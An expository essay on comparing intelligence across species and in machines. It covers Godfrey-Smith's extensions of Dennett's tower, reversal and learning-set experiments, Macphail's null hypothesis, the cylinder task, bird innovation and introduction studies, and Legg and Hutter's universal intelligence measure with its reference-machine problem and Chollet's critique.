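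No animal in the table clearly has instrumental conditioning but lacks classical conditioning, so the nesting holds for now. Box jellyfish could become an exception if their learning turned out to be instrumental and they failed good tests of classical conditioning. The new results matter more for ideas about when learning evolved. Anemones and box jellyfish belong to the two main branches of the Cnidaria, so they may have inherited associative learning from an ancestor they share with us. Botton-Amiot and colleagues point out that cnidarians may instead have evolved it separately, using different mechanisms.

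### Where the tower branches

Beyond Skinnerian creatures, Godfrey-Smith finds no fixed order. He describes four ways in which an animal can go further:

- Carnapian creatures learn abstract relations. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes also choose the larger of a new pair, even if the smaller one looks more like the shape that earned the reward before.
- Pearlian creatures understand causes well enough to intervene. After seeing the wind shake fruit from a branch, such an animal could shake the branch itself, without having to do so by accident first.
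- Mimetic creatures copy what others do. Researchers have reported imitation in red-footed tortoises and stingrays and, more controversially, in octopuses.
- Tolmanian creatures form something like a map. Honeybees can get home after experimenters have moved them, which defeats the desert ant's method of keeping track of distance and direction.

An animal might have any combination of these abilities. Godfrey-Smith suggests that bees may be able to map, abstract and copy, but have no rich notion of cause. New Caledonian crows, famous for using tools, failed a test for such a notion in 2014. Alex Taylor and colleagues let crows and two-year-old children get rewards from a puzzle box in a way that should have shown them a new method of working it. The children used the new method, but the crows only repeated actions that had already earned them food.

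The ability to test actions internally probably builds on one or more of these four abilities, but it is unclear which. Godfrey-Smith also criticises Dennett for sometimes making the Popperian level too easy to reach. Dennett counted an animal as Popperian if it used any information from its surroundings to decide which actions to try first, so he included fish. But the Humean animal that backs away from the sound of water does this too. If a Popperian creature must work out an action's consequences before performing it, people qualify, and a few other mammals and birds may.

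The jumping spider *Portia* may also qualify, since it can choose a route it has never practised. But the 2013 survey contained no reports of instrumental conditioning, or learning by trial and error, in spiders. If *Portia* can plan a route but can't learn this way, even the order of Dennett's own levels is wrong. It is at least as likely that spiders can learn by trial and error and the survey missed it.

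### Reading a ranking from a tree

Evolution produces a tree because populations split and their descendants keep changing on every branch. The jellyfish lineage has been evolving for as long as ours has since the two separated, and under different pressures, so a living jellyfish is not an ancestor of ours that stopped partway. *Animal Intelligence* and many later works arranged animals in ascending order, and biologists still sometimes read evolutionary trees as ladders of progress. *Revisiting nerve nets* criticises this habit in the literature on cnidarians. It argues that the most advanced nerve nets in jellyfish are "not preludes to something better" but highly evolved ways of coordinating a swimming bell.

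A tree can still contain a partial ranking. If instrumental conditioning evolved several times, but only ever in lineages that already had classical conditioning, then we can place the animals with both above those with only classical conditioning. The ranking compares sets of abilities. One animal ranks above another if it can do everything that the other can and something more:

- {classical, instrumental} ranks above {classical}.
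- {classical, instrumental, maps} and {classical, instrumental, causes} have no order, because each contains something that the other lacks.

We can't use this method to decide whether an animal that makes maps ranks above or below one that understands causes. Counting abilities would not help, because the count would depend on whether we treated map-making as one ability or several. Even the lower part of the ranking could fail if some lineage lost classical conditioning but kept instrumental conditioning. And if every living animal with one ability also had another, that would not prove the second is necessary for the first, since the second might just be easier to evolve first.

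People also choose which abilities to include in a ranking, and they tend to choose those that lead to humans. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, make this objection to Dennett's tower and similar schemes. They suggest looking for changes in the organisation of nervous systems that made new abilities possible. In a nematode, signals run mostly one way, from the senses to the muscles. An insect's brain has many loops that can keep a signal active after its cause has gone, which helps the insect connect events that happen at different times. Making new abilities possible is a better reason to treat a change as important than how impressive people find the result. But their sequence of five architectures also ends with the human brain, so it doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

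### Kinds of learning and success

Even a complete ranking by kind of learning would not show which animals are best at reaching their goals, because it describes how an animal can find a suitable response, not how often it does. A Darwinian creature in a stable habitat can do better than a Skinnerian one, and a Popperian creature with a bad model of its surroundings can do worse than either.

The box jellyfish seems to have the kind of learning its habitat requires. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), rain, algae and waves change how dark a root looks from day to day, even at the same distance. A fixed rule for when to turn would often be wrong, but a rule learned in the morning will probably work for the rest of the day. Learning abstract relations might not help the jellyfish avoid roots.

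A new kind of learning can spread without making a population more successful. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1989 with a model that Godfrey-Smith describes. Suppose the right behaviour gets an animal 10 units of food, and learning it by trial and error uses up 2. Learners always find the right behaviour, so they net 8. Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation, but in one generation out of ten the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong.

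The first copiers imitate learners, are right 90 per cent of the time and earn 9, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. If p is the proportion of copiers and q the average probability that a copier is right, then:

q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

Copying stops spreading when copiers gain as much as learners, which happens when q is 0.8 and p is about 0.56. More than half of the population then copies, and the average animal gains 8 units, the same as when nobody copied.

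The result that social learning can leave a population no better off assumes that animals copy blindly. Those that imitated only successful neighbours, or went back to trial and error when copying failed, could do better. Godfrey-Smith cites Michael Tomasello's argument that sophisticated imitation had enormous consequences for human evolution.

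## Comparing the flexibility of species by experiment

The kinds of learning an animal is capable of do not tell us how readily it changes its behaviour when circumstances change. To measure this, psychologists have given several species the same problem and compared their scores. Biologists have also counted the new things that wild animals do, and checked which species survive in places new to them.

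### Switching the rewarded option

In a reversal task, an experimenter puts food under a yellow cup but not a grey one until the animal reliably chooses yellow. The experimenter then moves the food to the grey cup and counts the mistakes the animal makes before it reliably chooses grey. This measures how quickly the animal gives up a response that has stopped working. If the experimenter keeps switching the food between the cups and the animal makes fewer mistakes each time, it has learned something about how the task works, as well as which cup holds the food.

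In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared monkeys, rats, pigeons, turtles and fish on repeated reversals. His rats improved from one reversal to the next, but his fish did not. He also gave the animals a choice in which one option paid off on, say, 70 per cent of trials and the other on the remaining 30 per cent. Rats tended to settle on the better option, which pays off 70 per cent of the time. Fish divided their choices in the same proportion as the rewards, which pays off only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Bitterman ran both problems with positions and with visual cues, and classed each animal's behaviour as ratlike or fishlike:

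| Animal | Reversal, positions | Unequal odds, positions | Reversal, visual cues | Unequal odds, visual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Rat | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Pigeon | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
| Turtle | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |
| Fish | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |

These results are weaker evidence for a ranking of species than they look. Bitterman knew that nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, so he proposed testing each species at several levels of hunger. If the fish failed at every level, hunger could not explain the failure. But an experimenter can vary only the conditions he thinks of, and other researchers, and later Bitterman himself, found conditions in which fish did improve over repeated reversals. The choice with unequal odds is also a doubtful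 measure of intelligence, since people often divide their guesses as the fish did.

### Learning sets

Harry Harlow had devised a different measure in 1949. He showed rhesus monkeys two objects, one of which had food under it, and gave them several trials with that pair before replacing it with a new one. The monkeys worked through more than 300 pairs. The first choice with a new pair can only be a guess, but it reveals where the food is, so the second choice shows whether the monkey has learned from the first. Their second choices were little better than chance with the earliest pairs, but about 97 per cent were correct by the end.

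The monkeys had acquired what Harlow called a learning set. Whatever the objects were, they could stay with the first one they chose if it had food under it and switch if it did not. A learning-set task therefore measures transfer to new problems, whereas a reversal task measures how well an animal overcomes a habit it has just formed.

Psychologists soon tested other mammals for learning sets. Rhesus monkeys improved faster than squirrel monkeys, which improved faster than cats, and rats hardly improved at all. This seemed to rank the species by intelligence until 1974, when Slotnick and Katz replaced the visual cues with smells and their rats formed learning sets quickly. A bottlenose dolphin likewise did far better with sounds than dolphins had with visual patterns.

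### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that researchers had found it hard to show that any difference in performance between species was due to intellectual capacity rather than to "contextual variables" such as perception or motivation. He therefore proposed the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in what they can learn or in how well they learn it. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

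This hypothesis is hard to refute because an animal that fails a test might have passed under conditions that nobody has tried. One successful goldfish would show that goldfish can form learning sets, but a thousand failures wouldn't show that they can't. If five conditions might matter, such as the food and the type of cue, and each has four possible settings, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations to test. Even then, a sceptic can always suggest a sixth condition.

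Macphail expected support for his hypothesis to grow as attempts to disprove it failed. But a failed attempt supports a hypothesis only if the attempt could have succeeded, and his standard made success very unlikely. A better test is to specify beforehand which condition is responsible for a difference, and then change that condition. The experiment with smells did this for rats. If a difference remains after researchers have changed every condition that seemed relevant, an unknown condition becomes a less convincing explanation, though nobody can rule it out.

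Two reviews disagree about how much of the hypothesis still holds. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) uses research on birds to argue that species differ in intelligence, and that some intelligent behaviour depends on more than learned associations. Colombo and Scarf, in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), accept that species don't differ in kind but think they differ in degree, mainly in how far an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables before an animal succeeds.

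This concession matters if intelligence is success in changed circumstances. An animal that can solve a problem only with smells succeeds in fewer circumstances than one that can also solve it with sounds or pictures. On this account, the range of contexts in which an animal succeeds is part of its ability, whereas Macphail treated context as something that hides ability.

Not every contextual variable counts in this way, though. A snake that ate last week may ignore the food because it isn't hungry, so its failure isn't evidence of how well it pursues its goals. Wariness is another problem. In 2025 the ManyBirds project reported tests on more than 1,400 birds of 136 species, and found large differences in how long they hesitated to eat beside an unfamiliar object. An experimenter who gave all these species the same new apparatus would partly be measuring their caution. The choice of contexts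 can also favour one species, as tests based on smell would probably favour rats over people.

### Reaching round a transparent barrier

Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 567 animals from 36 species in 2014. They presented the work as a study of self-control, and used two tasks:

- In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal has to go to an end again, without first bumping into the side as it reaches for the food it can see.
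- In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under one container. It then watches the experimenter move the food to another container, and has to search there instead of in the usual place.

Great apes scored highest, and absolute brain size best predicted a species' score. Brain size relative to body size also predicted scores among primates, but less well. Only seven of the species were birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three species of the crow family. The table combines their results with some of the earlier ones.

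| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct first responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100 |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100 |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97 |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95 |
| Coyote | 85.2 | 95 |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92 |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80 |
| Domestic dog | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3 |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 76.7 |

Jackdaws did at least as well as bonobos, with brains about a seventieth the size. Absolute brain size therefore can't be a general measure of this ability, although Kabadayi and colleagues found that it predicted scores among the ten bird species tested. In the dog family, the order is the opposite of what brain size would predict, with coyotes well ahead of wolves.

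But these results do not show that ravens are as intelligent as chimpanzees, or even that they are equally good at controlling their movements. Both species got the highest possible score, so the task was too easy to separate them. The experiment also tested only five ravens, with ten trials each. If a raven's true success rate were 94 per cent, like a gorilla's, the five would still get all 50 trials right in about one in 22 experiments.

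Low scores are ambiguous too, since an animal may bump into the tube because it doesn't understand transparent surfaces. Zebra finches, two kinds of sparrow and orange-winged amazon parrots improved over the ten trials, which suggests they were learning about the material. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had known transparent objects since they were young. The scoring also penalises this kind of learning. A bird that bumps into the tube four times and never again gets 60 per cent, the same as one that makes four mistakes at random over the ten trials.

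The size of the cylinder also affects the results. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that domestic cats matched apes and crows with large cylinders but did worse with smaller ones. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet the parrots in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* did much worse on the cylinder task than the crows had. Either parrots are good at waiting but bad at stopping a movement, or the task is a poor measure of their ability to stop.

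In *The comparative science of “self-control”*, Michael Beran had already objected to the term "self-control", because neither of MacLean's tasks requires an animal to give up a small reward now for a better one later. Kabadayi and colleagues agreed, and criticised the A-not-B task for giving each animal only one test trial. Performance on this task also depends on attention to human hands, and in another study New Caledonian crows did significantly better on it after being trained to follow a hand.

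### Innovations and introductions

Counting innovations avoids the problem of designing an apparatus. The biologist Louis Lefebvre and his colleagues searched ornithology journals for reports of wild birds eating a food or using a feeding technique that was new for their species. Blue tits opening milk bottles are the classic example of a new technique. People watch some species much more than others, so the researchers adjusted each species' count for how much had been published about it.

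*Behavioral flexibility* reviews this work. Lefebvre's team compared 17 orders of birds from North America and the British Isles, and first found that orders with more innovations had larger forebrains for their body size. Researchers later reported similar correlations in Australasian birds, primates and carnivores. *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, 2009) then separated new techniques from new foods, and attributed the correlation in birds to the techniques. This makes sense, because a bird that eats almost anything will keep meeting new foods without being inventive.

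Journal reports of innovations seldom show how much the new means helped the animal. Introductions of birds to foreign countries come closer to testing whether animals succeed in changed circumstances. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment* (2005), Sol, Duncan and colleagues examined 645 introductions of 195 species. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, even after the team allowed for factors such as how much effort people put into the introduction. The team also linked this success to innovation.

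In these cases people had chosen the place, and it was new to the lineage, so the birds had not simply moved somewhere that suited them. But a species can establish itself without its individuals being flexible, for example by breeding fast or tolerating cold. Sol's team compared many species so that such differences would partly cancel out, but the result is still a correlation.

Later studies make the explanation more complicated:

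- *Smart Moves* reports the same pattern in introduced amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, perhaps because food was scarce and a large brain uses a lot of energy.
- *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* links innovation directly to success in new places. But in 144 introduced species, innovation had almost no correlation with brain size (r = −0.046).

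So brain size may be a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, at least among the birds that people choose to introduce. If innovative birds succeed abroad whatever their brain size, there is better evidence that flexibility helps them than that large brains do.

### Whether the measures agree

Researchers have called all of these "behavioural flexibility". Audet and Lefebvre (2017), in *What's flexible in behavioral flexibility?*, objected that the tasks are not equivalent and that one term should not cover so many unrelated traits. If the tasks all depended on a single ability, species that did well on one should tend to do well on the others.

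Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, tested this on 203 birds of 15 species. Each bird had to get food out of four puzzles by pulling, flipping, piercing or dragging something. It also learned to choose one of two colours, learned to choose the other a day later, and took the cylinder task. Species that learned the first colour quickly also tended to learn the reversal quickly, but no other two of these abilities were correlated. Only success with the puzzles was related to new feeding techniques in the wild and to brain size.

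One reason may be that persistence helps with some tasks and hinders others. A bird that keeps pecking at a stuck lid will probably get it open, but one that keeps pecking at the old colour after a reversal will do badly. Shy birds in the experiment were worse at the puzzles but better at reversal and at the cylinder. Griffin, Guez and colleagues (2013), in *Tracking Changing Environments*, found a similar trade-off in Indian mynas. The mynas that solved a feeding puzzle fastest also learned fastest which cue predicted food, but they were slower to adjust when the cues changed their meaning.

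Fifteen species is a small sample, so the correlations that Audet and colleagues found are more certain than the absence of the others. They estimated the effect of absolute brain size on the number of trials each task took, where a negative number means that larger-brained species needed fewer trials. The estimate was −0.59 for the puzzles (95 per cent interval −1.02 to −0.17) and −0.28 for reversal (−0.62 to 0.07). The interval for reversal includes zero, but also effects almost as large as the estimate for the puzzles.

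Among individuals of one species, scores on different tasks do correlate weakly. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, reported a general factor in pigeons, like the one psychologists find in people who take several mental tests. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, such a factor accounts for 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in several animal studies. But Poirier and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185, which means that one score accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in another (0.185²).

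These figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the share of the variation that the main factor accounts for is:

[1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

If five tests have a correlation of 0.185 with each other, a single factor accounts for 35 per cent of the variation in them. With three tests at the same correlation it accounts for 46 per cent, and even with three completely unrelated tests it would account for 33 per cent. So a factor that accounts for a third of the variation in a short set of tests is very weak evidence of general intelligence. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that even a stronger factor might mean only that all the tests require the same kind of learning.

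Tasks that share a name can also give different results. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed five tests of "inhibition" that an earlier team had given to seven primate species. Waiting for a larger reward grouped with the A-not-B task, and the other three tasks formed a separate group. In two of those three, the animal had to get food from behind a transparent screen, and in the third it had to ignore the middle of three cups when the food moved. Dunbar and Shultz thought that these three had more to do with understanding physical causes. Seven species are far too few to settle how five tasks are related, but the split is another reason not to add their scores together.

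They also concluded that only monkeys and apes have the kind of self-control that the A-not-B task requires. This goes well beyond the evidence. At most four bird species took that task in MacLean's study, and each bird had only one test trial. Monkeys and apes are also close relatives, so their success may reflect a single evolutionary change.

### Making an animal more flexible

Experiments on great-tailed grackles, birds that have spread rapidly across North America, show that flexibility can depend on an individual's past. In 2016 Corina Logan reported that grackles that quickly reversed a colour preference were not especially quick to change their behaviour in another task or to solve problems. Her team later tried to change the birds' flexibility through training. Some grackles had to reverse their preference repeatedly until they did so quickly, while others reversed it once and then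 had similar practice without reversals. The birds trained on many reversals were afterwards quicker to switch to a new way into a puzzle box when the old one stopped working, and they found more ways in.

This is better evidence of a connection between the tasks than a correlation would be, because the experimenters changed one ability and observed an effect on the other. It also makes species comparisons harder to interpret. If a few weeks of training can make a grackle more flexible, a difference between wild grackles and captive jays may reflect the birds' past experience rather than their species.

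Lukas (2024), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*, examined how the trained birds had changed. In the model, a bird gives each option a value and moves that value part of the way towards the latest result. A second quantity sets how strongly the bird prefers the option with the higher value. Once the food disappears from the yellow option, yellow loses half its value after about 23 visits if each empty visit removes 3 per cent of what remains, and after about 11 if each removes 6 per cent. The grackles were still learning by association, but training seems to have made them update faster and rely a little less on the preference they already had.

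### How far association can go

Researchers have used other simulations to test whether learned associations could explain behaviour that looks much more sophisticated. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath reported that ravens could plan. The birds had learned to open a box with a particular tool. When the box was gone, they chose the tool from among several useless objects, and used it when the box came back, up to 17 hours later.

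Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulated animal with no idea of the future could produce similar results:

1. During training, the animal repeatedly gets food just after using the tool, so the tool itself acquires value.
2. The other objects never lead to food, so they acquire little or none.
3. When the animal later has to choose, it takes the object with the highest value.
4. When the box returns, the sight of the box and the tool together triggers the response it learned in training.

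The experiment can't rule out this explanation, though it doesn't show that ravens work this way. A test modelled on the devalued food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment might better distinguish this explanation from planning. If the ravens learned that the box would never return, a bird that was planning should lose interest in the tool, while one guided by the tool's acquired value should keep choosing it, at least for a while.

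Time also limits what animals can learn by association. If reaching food takes four steps and an animal could do any of ten things at each, there are 10,000 possible sequences, and an animal trying them at random would probably give up or starve. But if it starts one step from the food, it can find the last step in about ten tries. Whatever it saw just before that step then becomes attractive, so it can learn the step before, and it might learn all four steps in about 40 tries. In a 2016 paper, Magnus Enquist, Lind and Stefano Ghirlanda argued that associative learning can produce optimal behaviour if animals have enough opportunities to learn, and that inborn tendencies can reduce the number they need.

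Even if every vertebrate learned by association alone, Macphail's conclusion would not follow. Two species with the same learning rule could differ greatly in what they try first, how fast they learn and how long they explore. One might reach its goals in new circumstances within a day while the other never did, and the account of intelligence as adaptability would then rank the first as more intelligent.

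### What can be ranked

The experiments let us rank species on a single task, provided the apparatus fits their bodies, they have similar experience of its materials, and few of them get full marks. The cylinder results only partly meet these conditions. They are good evidence that ravens can do very well on this task, but not that wolves can't.

Comparing close relatives removes some of these problems because their senses and bodies are more alike. In 2007 Alan Bond, Alan Kamil and Russell Balda tested three species of the crow family on repeated reversals. Pinyon jays, which live in large flocks, made fewer errors than Clark's nutcrackers or western scrub jays. But nutcrackers, which depend in winter on thousands of seeds they have hidden, remember places exceptionally well. Even within one family, the ranking depends on which ability is tested, and an overall ranking would require deciding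 how much weight to give reversal learning relative to memory for places.

A low correlation between abilities does not rule out such a ranking. A decathlon ranks athletes on events that have little in common, and defining intelligence by success does not require a single capacity behind every success. But the organisers of a decathlon choose the events and set the points, and no one has a comparable list for animals.

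Comparing species gets harder the more they differ. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence*, point out that a primate, an elephant or an octopus can grasp an object with a limb or a trunk, while a bird, a fish or a whale has to use its mouth. They suggest giving each species a profile of its abilities instead of a place on one scale. Profiles still allow some rankings. A chimpanzee can adapt its behaviour to far more circumstances than a nematode worm can, so no reasonable choice of tests would reverse their order. But the choice of tests could easily decide whether a raven or a gorilla ranks higher.

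## Formal measures of success across environments

Whether a raven ranks above a gorilla can depend on the choice of tests. One solution is to include every test. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score that covers every problem a computer could pose, with a fixed rule for how much each one counts. The score makes the idea of intelligence as success in many circumstances precise enough to calculate with, at least in small examples.

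### From a definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter begin by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, whatever actions the environment rewards.

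The agent is a policy, written π, that gives the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, likewise gives the probability of each observation and reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

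Measuring success requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers often discount later rewards, but a discount of 5 per cent per round greatly reduces the weight of anything more than about 20 rounds away. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total rewards can never exceed 1. Each environment determines how much an agent can earn early and how much later, and the agent's expected total, V, always lies between 0 and 1.

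The "wide range" of environments means every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This includes games of chance, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally.

Legg and Hutter weight environments using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity, but most long irregular strings have no short program. An environment's weight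 is 2 to the power of −K, so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing will succeed. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because an agent using Occam's razor compares possible explanations of its environment, and the simplest explanation may not lead to the simplest solution.

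### Why a high score requires learning

The formula contains only weights and rewards, with no term for learning, and each agent follows a single policy throughout. But that policy can make later actions depend on earlier results, and an agent whose policy doesn't do this will fail in many environments.

Suppose the coin game has three versions that look the same to the player. In one version the coins are fair, in another each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and in the third, 20 per cent. Always guessing one head is right 50, 32 and 32 per cent of the time, an average of 38. A player who counts the heads and switches to the best guess will eventually be right 50, 64 and 64 per cent of the time, an average of about 59, which is higher than any fixed guess can achieve.

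In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) accept that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any particular environment, especially at first, when it is still learning and makes mistakes.

Learning also helps because simpler environments get more weight. In another of their examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. After a dozen rounds, it is sensible to keep saying yes. But in this game, a yes in the thirteenth round gets you shot, and a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The deadly game has a lower weight because it takes longer to describe than a game in which yes always wins the note, so the sensible player does better on average.

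If every possible environment counted equally, experience would not help an agent predict what comes next, since for every environment in which a pattern continued there would be another in which it broke. This is roughly the "no free lunch" theorem, which some critics have used to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally.

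Legg and Hutter illustrate their measure with some very simple agents. One keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and takes that action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. They argue that it would score higher than Deep Blue because it could exploit simple patterns in a great many environments, while Deep Blue could only play chess. If describing chess takes even 100 bits, perfect play adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to Deep Blue's score.

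An agent that also remembers its previous action can succeed where the reward depends on alternating between two actions. One that looks two steps ahead can succeed on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little and climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two rounds. Each improvement generally raises the score, so the measure ranks these agents in the order we would expect.

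### A different machine, a different winner

Measuring an environment's complexity requires choosing a computer, known as the reference machine, to run programs on. The choice matters when comparing, for example, a specialist that does very well in one environment and badly elsewhere with a learner that does moderately well everywhere.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
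|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Their scores are:

- Specialist: 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.256
- Learner: 0.6/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.6/32 = 0.244

The specialist scores higher overall, although the learner earns three times as much in two of the three environments. One more environment like C would make their scores equal, and a second would put the learner ahead. If A took 3 bits to describe on another machine and B took 2, the specialist's score would fall to 0.169 while the learner's stayed at 0.244, reversing their order without any change in either agent.

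One machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines raises a complexity by at most the translator's length. But even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew that which of two agents ranked higher could depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose a machine.

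In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter later proved how large the effect can be. Their result concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments it might be in. No real computer could run AIXI, but it has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed that a different choice of reference machine can put AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any policy a computer can carry out, however foolish, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

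A hypothetical machine shows how a foolish policy can do so well. Consider an environment that gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that always answers "no", and gives no further reward after the first "yes". The machine runs this environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", and runs any ordinary program only if 20 zeros come before it. The "no" environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than one millionth. An agent that can only say "no" therefore comes within a millionth of the highest possible score. An agent that says "yes" in the first round scores less than a millionth, however well it does in every other environment.

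This machine can still run every program, so there is no purely mathematical reason to reject it. It looks rigged, but a defender of the measure has to explain what makes another machine natural. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), mentions one possible restriction, choosing symmetric weights that give an agent acting at random a score of exactly one half. If, for example, every environment had an equally weighted twin with the rewards reversed, an agent that ignored its rewards would lose in one twin whatever it gained in the other. The agent that always says "no" would therefore also score one half, and only an agent that responded to its rewards could do better. This would rule out the worst results, but changing the machine could still reverse the ranking of two agents that both learn.

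Even with an agreed machine, no one could calculate the exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter distinguish between defining intelligence and testing for it, and propose estimating the score from a sample of environments. A more basic worry is that the simplest environments get most of the weight, though they may have little to do with what anyone means by intelligence. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

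### Cockroaches and microbes

If intelligence is success in many environments, cockroaches and microbes seem more intelligent than people, because they thrive in more places. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success. Chen gives viruses that can infect several host species as another example.

Legg and Hutter distinguish environments by what an agent observes and which actions are rewarded, so a habitat is not an environment in their sense. A cockroach has much the same problem in a kitchen, a sewer or a ship's hold, where it must find scraps and avoid being crushed. A slight change to the coins in the coin game, however, makes it a different environment, even if it is played in the same room. The measure also includes an enormous number of environments that reward things other than survival,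 and a cockroach would probably do badly in most of them.

The objection also rests on a confusion between what a creature does and what its body can withstand. If a tardigrade survives freezing whatever it does, the cold is like the environment that always gives the maximum reward. To compare the policies of a tardigrade and a person, we would have to imagine each controlling the same body. Both would survive the cold in the tardigrade's body, but in the person's body only the person's policy might lead to finding a coat.

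A lineage of bacteria is harder to exclude. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria, but resistant ones multiply, so the lineage responds differently to the next dose. Legg and Hutter put no limits on what happens inside an agent, so their formula allows us to treat the whole lineage as a single agent. An experimenter could even "reward" it for other things by deciding which bacteria reproduce. To keep evolutionary adaptation separate from intelligence, we have to add that the agent must be an individual.

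These replies depend on separating a policy from the body that carries it out. This makes sense for a computer program, which can play one game after another through the same channel. It is much less clear how to do it for an octopus, whose arms affect both what it can do and what it can find out. The same difficulty arises with cockroaches, which is part of the reason the measure avoids the cockroach objection.

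### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does but not how much help it had beforehand. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to this kind of measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that testing skill alone won't lead to general intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill its output.

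In a simplified form, his measure is:

efficiency = skill gained ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He also accounts for the range of tasks and how far each differs from what the system has already met. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 100. If they began with the same relevant knowledge, the first was more efficient. If the first already knew a very similar game, her result is less impressive.

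Chollet's measure makes learning part of intelligence. A look-up table like Block's, extended to every environment, would score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure, and they say they don't care how inefficient it is. Chollet would attribute its success to prior knowledge.

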